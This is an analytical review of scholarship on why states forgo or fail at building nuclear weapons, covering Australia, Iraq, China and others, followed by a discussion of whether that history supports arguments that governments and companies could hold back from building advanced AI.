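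In February 1968 Australian defense planners recommended joining the NPT. At a March meeting, Gorton's principal secretary and Philip Baxter, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that Australia could build a credible deterrent and did not have to do what Washington wanted. DFAT's *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a volume of official documents, shows the same division between the Department of External Affairs, which pressed for an early signature, and agencies that wanted to preserve the nuclear option. Officials estimated that within seven to ten years, and for 144 million Australian dollars, the country could have a reactor program making enough plutonium for 30 bombs a year.

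During the 1969 election campaign Gorton proposed a 500-megawatt nuclear power plant at Jervis Bay, on the coast of New South Wales. Thirty years later he admitted that it had appealed to him partly because "it could make an atomic bomb". Most of his colleagues did not share this aim, so he and Baxter had to argue for the plant on economic grounds. That weakened their case for a Canadian reactor that was well suited to making plutonium, and the commission's scientists preferred a British design that was not.

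Gorton reluctantly signed the NPT in February 1970 but did not ratify it, and he lost office in March 1971 before the cabinet made a final decision on the plant. His successor, McMahon, shelved the plant. Gough Whitlam's Labor government, which took power in December 1972, ratified the treaty within weeks and cancelled the plant. Whitlam was also a nationalist, but did not regard China as a mortal enemy.

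Australia's policy changed with its leaders while its geography and main adversary stayed the same, which is good evidence for Hymans. But Gorton governed when Britain was withdrawing forces from Asia and President Nixon was telling allies to do more for their own defense, so any Australian leader would have had new reasons to doubt the country's protectors. The 1957 speech helps separate the two explanations, because Gorton wanted a bomb a decade before those changes.

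### Can identity be measured before the decision?

A theory of this kind risks circularity. An analyst who knows that a leader wanted the bomb can easily find fear and pride in that leader's speeches. Counting statements by fixed rules reduces the risk, and Gorton's views were on record long before he took office. But McMahon's score is clearly wrong, as Hymans acknowledges. He says the speech data are only one indicator of a leader's identity and not always the best one. That is reasonable, but it allows an analyst to set a score aside when it doesn't match what the leader did.

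How Hymans arrived at the theory is a larger problem. In *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2021) recalls that his original hypothesis included only hostility toward an enemy. Australia contradicted it, because every prime minister from Menzies to McMahon feared Asian communism but only Gorton pushed hard for a bomb. On a flight from Sydney to New Delhi, Hymans added a second dimension, national pride, and sorted the prime ministers again on a napkin, which left Gorton as the only oppositional nationalist. He later also replaced his scheme for coding speeches, though he says the results mostly changed little.

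It is reasonable to revise a theory when the evidence contradicts it, but Australia can't then serve as an independent test, so the other countries matter more. Hymans dates France's decision to build the bomb to 1954. He found that French supporters and opponents of the bomb feared Germany about equally but disagreed over whether France could stand up to it alone. That supports the second dimension, although he began his French research before he thought of it.

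Argentina is a better test. Hymans arrived expecting to confirm that the military government of 1976 to 1983 had sought nuclear weapons. A senior nuclear official gave him a box of secret documents from the period, including minutes of high-level meetings and detailed budgets, and he concluded from them that Argentina had never pursued the bomb. His sportsmanlike nationalist type explains why a government that did not want the bomb would still build advanced nuclear facilities and reject the NPT. If he is right, Argentina is also weaker evidence for Solingen's theory, since economic reformers had no weapons program to end.

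India is a harder case for Hymans. He argues that Jawaharlal Nehru's conception of the nation remained dominant among Indian leaders into the 1990s, and he dates the decision for the bomb to 1998, though he grants that the date is open to question. Yet in his second book he counts India among the countries that had launched a dedicated weapons project before 1970, and treats the 1974 explosion as that project's success. If that is correct, leaders who were not oppositional nationalists started a bomb project, which weakens the first book's argument. The second book's findings would change little if India were dropped from its count.

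Leah and Lyon (2010) offer another reading of the Australian evidence in *Three visions of the bomb*. They find three long-lived positions, which they call Menzian, Gortonian and disarmer. These resemble Hymans's three Australian identities, but Leah and Lyon distinguish them by views on deterrence, arms control, international order and Australia's own need for nuclear weapons. Perhaps Gorton and Menzies disagreed about the bomb itself as much as about national identity. Potter and Mukhatzhanova's complaint about overinterpreted evidence applies to Hymans's book as well as Solingen's. They also note that Hymans and Solingen make different assumptions about how rational leaders are.

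Other scholars have looked for traits that are easier to observe. Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz, in *When Leaders Matter* (2015), found that leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks, in *Making It Personal* (2014), found the same of personalist dictatorships, in which one ruler faces few checks from a party or the military. Researchers can record both traits before any nuclear decision and compare many more countries than Hymans did. But these findings are averages, and some cases don't fit them. Gorton, an elected prime minister and former fighter pilot, was neither a rebel nor a dictator, and India and Pakistan both had elected leaders when they tested in 1998.

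### Why so many programs failed

Hymans's second theory begins with a surprising trend in nuclear weapons projects. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counts seventeen dedicated projects, those to which top leaders were clearly committed.

| | Launched before 1970 | Launched since 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | 10 |
| Got the bomb | 7 | 3 |
| Failed | 0 | 6 |
| Undecided in 2012 | 0 | 1 (Iran) |
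| Average time to the bomb, successful projects | About 7 years | About 17 years |

The three later successes were South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. If a project's starting date were unrelated to its outcome, there would be only about a 1 percent chance of all six failures falling in the later group. One would expect later projects to succeed more often, since nuclear knowledge and equipment have become easier to get.

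Hymans gives the NPT only part of the credit for the slowdown, because inspections and export controls were weak until the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown started. He doesn't blame poverty either, since he reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the countries that failed had a higher average income per person when they started than those that succeeded.

Hymans attributes the slowdown in nuclear weapons projects to a change in the kinds of states pursuing them. Most early projects were in developed countries, where institutions made it hard for politicians to interfere in technical work. Most later ones were in developing countries with what he calls neopatrimonial institutions, in which a "big man" rules and officials expect to take orders on everything. A ruler who badly wants a bomb can slow the program down by setting impossible deadlines, promoting loyal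 people over competent ones, and trying to motivate scientists with money and threats. The scientists lose control of their work and their pride in it. They avoid responsibility, tell the ruler what he wants to hear, and blame each other when something breaks.

### Iraq and China

Israel's bombing of the Osiraq reactor in 1981 angered Iraq's nuclear scientists and, according to Hymans, led Saddam Hussein to start a dedicated weapons project. It made some progress until Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took it over. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Kamel disrupted the program in May 1987 and abruptly replaced its method of enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. When he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take, Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed,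 and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had made no weapons-grade uranium.

China was poorer and more isolated, but it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its original target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its scientists from Mao Zedong's political campaigns. "As a manager, I am a servant," Nie liked to say. The early finish mattered because in 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent scientists to work on farms and badly damaged China's nuclear submarine project. If the bomb project had kept to its original schedule, it might have been badly damaged too.

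This is a clever use of an apparent exception, since China succeeded where its managers resisted the state's usual practices. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) debated the book with Hymans in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, and two of the reviewers found the link between state institutions and management too loose. Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union, which he considers neopatrimonial, had the second most efficient program in history. Hymans answered that institutions create tendencies but don't determine outcomes, and that states lie on a spectrum. In China's case, he said, Mao's faction had competed with a more bureaucratic one. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because when a weak state builds a bomb, one can usually find some part of the state that was well run.

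The statistical evidence is inconclusive. Hymans reported a correlation of 0.77 between an index of government capacity and project efficiency, then corrected it to −0.57 in the roundtable. He says the relationship is still statistically significant, but he calls the index very crude, and the corrected correlation would account for only about a third of the variation.

The reviewer Gaurav Kampani questioned the Iraqi case. He argued that Saddam left his scientists mostly alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they still made little progress, partly because their chief, Jafar Dhia Jafar, ran the program in an authoritarian way and relied on an unproven technique. Iraq also built missiles and chemical weapons under the same regime. Hymans replied that Saddam "always had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks" but that political control became suffocating only under Kamel.

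Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's later research, based on archives and interviews with people from the Iraqi and Libyan programs, partly supports Kampani. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), she agrees with Hymans that weak states are bad at building bombs, but she questions how much control Saddam and Muammar Qaddafi had over their programs. Rulers who lacked competent institutions could not easily tell whether their scientists were making progress. She also thinks Iraq came close to succeeding, while Hymans thinks its program had already collapsed from within. The two agree about Libya, which bought centrifuge equipment from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In 2003 inspectors found much of it still in its packing crates.

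Too much interference and too little supervision can both ruin a project, and Iraq may have suffered from one and then the other. The evidence that weak institutions cause failure is therefore stronger than the evidence for Hymans's particular mechanism.

### Pakistan, North Korea and easier centrifuges

Hymans claimed that badly run states usually take longer to get the bomb and fail more often, not that they cannot get it. Pakistan and North Korea both took longer. They and South Africa averaged 17 years, and South Africa finished fairly quickly, so the other two must have taken even longer than that. North Korea's first test, in 2006, largely fizzled, and Hymans wrote that the second did not work properly either.

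But both countries did succeed, and in 2013 Hymans endorsed skepticism about how soon they would expand or improve their arsenals. North Korea has since conducted three more nuclear tests, including by far its largest in 2017. Bad management is evidently more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it.

R. Scott Kemp gives a reason to expect shorter delays in future. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that many developing countries now have the technical ability to build simple gas centrifuges, good enough to enrich uranium for a weapon, even without foreign help. If a small team can do the work, a government may need only one competent group instead of a well-run bureaucracy. Hymans had already answered a more general version of this argument by pointing out that projects slowed down while technology spread. His point is fair about the past but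 less reassuring if the hardest step has since become easier, though Obeidi's cracked rotor shows that bullying can spoil a small team's work too.

The second theory and Way and Weeks's finding together suggest a partial explanation for the slowdown. Personalist dictators are more likely to want the bomb, but they tend to run states that have trouble building it. If centrifuges become easy enough for such states to build, what leaders want will matter more.

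### Failure is not restraint

The six failed projects on Hymans's list, those of Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria, did not all fail in the same way. South Korea stopped under American pressure, which is hard to blame on its scientists. An Israeli air raid destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007. In Yugoslavia, Josip Broz Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 test, but many of the scientists who might have built it had moved to the West. Libya's government chose to stop after its program had hardly worked for decades. Hymans thinks such cases are common, because leaders lose interest in programs that go badly.

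A country may lack nuclear weapons because its government never wanted them, gave them up, or tried to build them and failed. Tito's Yugoslavia belongs in the last group, so its lack of a bomb isn't evidence that norms, trade or diplomacy changed Tito's mind, and he might have had one with better scientists.

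## How writers on AI governance use this scholarship

Most countries that took an interest in nuclear weapons have none. Some governments changed course, some never really wanted a bomb, and others failed to build one. Some writers on AI governance use this record to argue that people could also decide not to build a dangerous kind of AI. They are responding to the view that "technology happens because it is possible," as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put it in 2019, paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer.

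### The argument against inevitability

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas asks whether the world could hold off on advanced AI if it turned out to be too dangerous. He thinks skeptics underestimate how often people have held back from technologies before. The skeptics argue that anyone who held back would leave the field to less careful rivals, and that governments would find a ban hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce. Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment.

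Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. His list also includes many other technologies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust" radiological weapons. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early version of the internet. Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

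Maas argues that people easily overlook technologies that states abandoned. They remember the weapons that states built, while abandoned plans end up in footnotes or leave no public record. When people notice an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked. Maas grants that governments dropped some projects because they looked unworkable or too expensive, but he also finds a few cases in which officials seem to have worried about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

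He is probably right that the list is too short. But the missing records also mean that there is no full list of the technologies states considered, so nobody can say how often they give up one that promises a large advantage. He also overstates the nuclear record when he describes "dozens of voluntarily cancelled" programs. Ten states, counting South Africa, built weapons, which leaves 21 to 28 of the programs he counts. By Bleek's count, most of the states that stopped had only explored the idea, and Iraq and Syria lost facilities to military force.

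Maas argues that restraint is worth having as a backup strategy for AI, but doesn't say that it is desirable now. He thinks restraint was easier in the past because the technology took a long time to develop, the payoff was uncertain, nothing profitable came out along the way, a single institution often controlled the work, and the public was averse to the technology. He sees little of this in AI.

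Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons program at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, makes a similar argument in a 2023 essay for Asterisk magazine. Jet engines, microwave ovens and other inventions of the 1940s spread around the world, but the bomb didn't. Few experts expected this. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build a bomb had yet "resisted the temptation" to do so. The secret study behind Kennedy's 1963 warning named eight states that might have one by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did. India and South Africa built theirs later, and the other four never built one.

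Robichaud thinks the great majority of states weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. He credits security guarantees, export controls and inspections, and the threat of sanctions or force, and he suspects that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons mattered even more. He concludes that "the possible is not inevitable." He also writes that any country willing to make the sacrifices would have succeeded "with time and luck". Hymans's findings make that doubtful, since six of the ten dedicated projects launched since 1970 failed, so some states without the bomb may never have had the choice that Robichaud attributes to them.

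Robichaud advises people not to despair if the first AI rules are weak, because governments took three decades and several shocks to build a strong nuclear regime. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* makes the related point that governments adopted the nuclear instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

The argument has also reached online forums. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a 2025 post about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities), cites similar examples as proof that developments called "inevitable" depend on choices, not physical law, though it concedes that the analogies are imperfect.

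### What they borrow and what they leave out

Maas's 2022 essay names none of the four scholars. He uses the tally of programs but no theory of why they stopped. Robichaud offers an explanation, parts of which resemble Levite's work on security guarantees and Rublee's on norms, but he cites neither. He cites Solingen only as the editor of a book on sanctions.

Maas used the scholarship more directly in an earlier article about military AI, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). He argues that institutions can strengthen norms enough to slow proliferation, and that organized groups of experts can push governments toward arms control. He also warns that many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents even if a person is nominally in control. He cites Solingen's 1994 article and Rublee's 2009 book, but not Levite or Hymans. His point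 about norms is close to Rublee's argument.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, surveys 43 English-language works that are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She searched academic databases and the web, then followed up references in the works she found. She excluded works that made no recommendations or did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory. She sorted the rest into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

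Those areas do not include why governments turn down a weapon they could have. The historical studies that Hatz reviews mostly concern the 1930s and 1940s, including scientists' attempts to keep fission research secret and the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Other works adapt deterrence theory, the IAEA, controls on fissile material or the regulation of nuclear power to AI. Hatz's references include Maas's 2019 article but not his later essay, Robichaud's essay, or anything by Levite, Solingen, Hymans or Rublee. Some of the 43 works may still cite them, as Maas does.

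Much of this literature borrows from the supply side of nonproliferation, which means keeping materials and knowledge out of the wrong hands. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose to keep AI chips, research secrets and trained models away from rogue actors. They also propose that rival powers deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), since each would be able to sabotage the others' AI infrastructure. Demand-side research gives a reason for caution, because an attack can strengthen a ruler's wish for what it was supposed to prevent. Hymans found that Israel's bombing of the Osiraq reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a dedicated weapons project.

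Ward-Jackson and McBride come closer to Levite in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026), which recommends "AI latency" for Europe instead of full AI sovereignty. In a summary of the article, Ward-Jackson explains that competing at the frontier takes more capital, energy and research than Europe can muster. They propose latency as a deliberate strategy, so it resembles nuclear hedging more than what Levite and Dalton call latency. But Europe would be holding back because it lacks the resources to lead, not because it thinks the technology is too dangerous.

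### Would the theories apply to AI?

None of these writers tests each of the four scholars' theories against AI, so the comparison in this table is this report's own analysis.

| Theory | What kept states from the bomb | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Levite | American pressure and protection | A stronger state can offer enough in exchange for restraint |
| Solingen | Rulers who relied on the world economy had a lot to lose | Building advanced AI costs rulers trade, loans or investment |
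| Hymans, on leaders | Few leaders were both fearful and proud enough to want it | Few leaders have a motive to build advanced AI |
| Hymans, on programs | Interfering rulers ruined their own projects | Bad management can stall AI development |
| Rublee | Officials were persuaded, conformed or followed another state | A norm changes what developers want, or makes defying it costly |

A protector is easiest to imagine for countries that are behind in AI. Washington could offer them access to American AI and help against AI-enabled attacks if they agreed not to develop certain systems. Hatz describes one such proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict supplies to outsiders. But no state could act as protector to the United States or China, which control more than two thirds of the world's computing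 power for advanced models, according to Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). Protection would also make up for less of what a country gives up than it does with nuclear weapons, because states want the bomb mainly for security and prestige but may also want AI for economic growth and better medicine.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how a state could use mechanisms built into AI chips to assure others that its AI will not threaten their security, so that they have no reason to attack first. This assurance resembles the pledge non-nuclear states sought from the nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. It might make AI development less dangerous, but the state giving it would keep most of the benefits of continuing that development.

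Solingen's condition looks almost reversed for AI. The exporters, banks and finance ministries that had reasons to oppose a bomb program have reasons to support AI, and nationalists may want it too, for independence. Her theory is more useful for countries that import their chips, because a government that needs foreign chips and capital is vulnerable to pressure, as South Korea's was in the 1970s. But a country that controls the supply of chips may prefer to use that leverage to stay ahead rather than to stop AI development.

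Hymans's theory of leaders does not transfer well to AI in general, because a leader can want AI for faster growth without having a mortal enemy. It may fit the narrower decision of whether to rush a dangerous system into use because a rival might do so first. Hymans expects oppositional nationalists to decide quickly, underestimate the risk of accidents and prefer to act alone, all of which would make that decision more dangerous. McNamara (2024) reports in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that Vladimir Putin has predicted that the leading AI power will eventually dominate the global order, and compared Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear program. A researcher could score such speeches as Hymans did, but the scores would leave out company executives, who make many of the important decisions.

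McNamara also doubts that Russia will outdo the leading AI powers, because of sanctions, emigration and authoritarian constraints on innovation. This is roughly what Hymans's second theory would predict. But a badly run AI program holds back only its own country or company, and many others are working on the same thing. A country whose program fails can also use someone else's model, since, as Klyman and Piliero point out, many models one generation behind the best are free to download. Nuclear weapons could not be obtained this way. Even if mismanagement did stall AI, that would count as failure rather than restraint.

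Writers on AI have said more about norms. McNamara thinks a treaty like the NPT could attach a stigma to the most dangerous uses of AI. But he expects the stigma to come under serious pressure, because AI is easy to copy once someone has paid to develop it, and because governments would first have to agree on which of its many dangers to single out. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that governance below the national level is insufficient when the rewards of harmful behavior outweigh normative sanctions, which they consider likely with AI. In Rublee's terms, this is more of a problem for social conformity than for persuasion, since someone who no longer wants to build a system gives up little by not building it.

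Robichaud hoped in 2023 that a norm was beginning to form, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had expressed concern about safety. He noted that the taboo on using nuclear weapons emerged only after people learned what had happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its leaders' concern may well have been sincere, but it has not led them to stop building AI.

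### First builders, revenue and private firms

The evidence on nuclear reversal comes mostly from countries that turned down a weapon other states already had. Sweden's decision not to build the bomb did not prevent the bomb from existing, and Sweden could hope for protection from a country that had one. If the leading AI developers decided against building superintelligence, they would be giving up something nobody had, without knowing whether a rival would build it anyway.

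The early nuclear powers are a closer match, and they did not show restraint. The United States used the bomb within weeks of its first test. Solingen leaves the first five nuclear powers out of her theory, and Robichaud acknowledges that efforts to limit existing arsenals were less successful than efforts to stop the bomb's spread. He writes that the two superpowers were still targeting each other with 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

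Even the first bomb may have been less inevitable than it now seems. The historian Philip Zelikow said in The Guardian that if the United States had not built one during the Second World War, it is "not clear to me when or possibly even if" anyone would have. This is one historian's counterfactual judgment, and it offers limited comfort because the Americans went ahead partly because they wrongly believed Germany was winning a race. AI developers could make the same mistake about each other.

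Some of Maas's other examples fit the AI case better than the nuclear programs do, because they concern technologies that no country deployed. One is Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, which nobody built. But a country that already had hydrogen bombs had little use for one that large, whereas AI companies expect their next models to be very valuable.

AI companies already earn a great deal from their current models. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites the Wall Street Journal in putting OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That figure had hardly changed in two months, and the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, so it still depends on investors. If they lost patience, OpenAI might have to slow down, regardless of its leaders' views on safety. However, its rival Anthropic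 had just raised $81 billion by going public.

A bomb program earns nothing before it succeeds, and a government can save money by closing it at any point, but an AI company that stopped development would lose existing customers. Something like hedging is also harder for the company, because it makes its money by putting new models to use, while a state can store enriched uranium for years.

Companies do most AI development. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. F. W. de Klerk could dismantle South Africa's bombs because the state owned them, but no AI company can halt the field by halting its own work. Governments could order companies to stop, and because computing power is concentrated, Washington and Beijing could do much of this between them. But they would be closing popular businesses with shareholders and lobbyists.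 McNamara adds that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the scientists in government nuclear programs did, which is a problem for Maas's hope that experts will push for arms control.

### Is nonproliferation the wrong framework?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the comparison more broadly in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Horowitz, who wrote *When Leaders Matter* with Matthew Fuhrmann, knows the nuclear scholarship well. He and Kahn describe AI as a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, and argue that it has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. A few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, but smugglers get around export controls, Chinese firms may catch up, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. AI's value also grows gradually as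 the technology improves, while even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position at once.

Horowitz and Kahn think export controls can gain time, as Levite wanted nonproliferation policy to do, but they do not expect controls to stop the spread of AI. They would rather build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely used products.

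Their argument about ingredients most weakens plans like that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to control chips and models. It is less of a problem for Robichaud, who stresses that many states held back even though they could have made the material for a bomb. If governments cannot control the inputs to AI, restraint will depend even more on what developers want. The other two arguments are harder for him to answer, because a technology with many uses has many supporters, and if its value rises gradually, developers have no obvious place to stop and a norm has no single act to forbid.

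Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could be different, because it might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. People who argue for restraint often have that kind of system in mind. So part of the disagreement is about what AI will become, and nuclear history can't settle that.

Hatz does not discuss Horowitz and Kahn's article, but she answers critics who say that AI and nuclear technology are too different. She accepts the differences and argues that the nuclear analogy has several uses that do not depend on close similarity. Researchers take concepts from deterrence theory, learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and cite radical proposals from the 1940s to get today's radical proposals considered. Sometimes they also learn from the differences, for example by working out why an agency modeled on the IAEA would have trouble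 monitoring software.

This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it only partly helps Maas and Robichaud. A single clear case of restraint refutes the claim that people build every technology they can, however little the bomb resembles AI. But nuclear history can help estimate the chances of restraint in AI only if whatever made governments hold back from the bomb also applies to AI.
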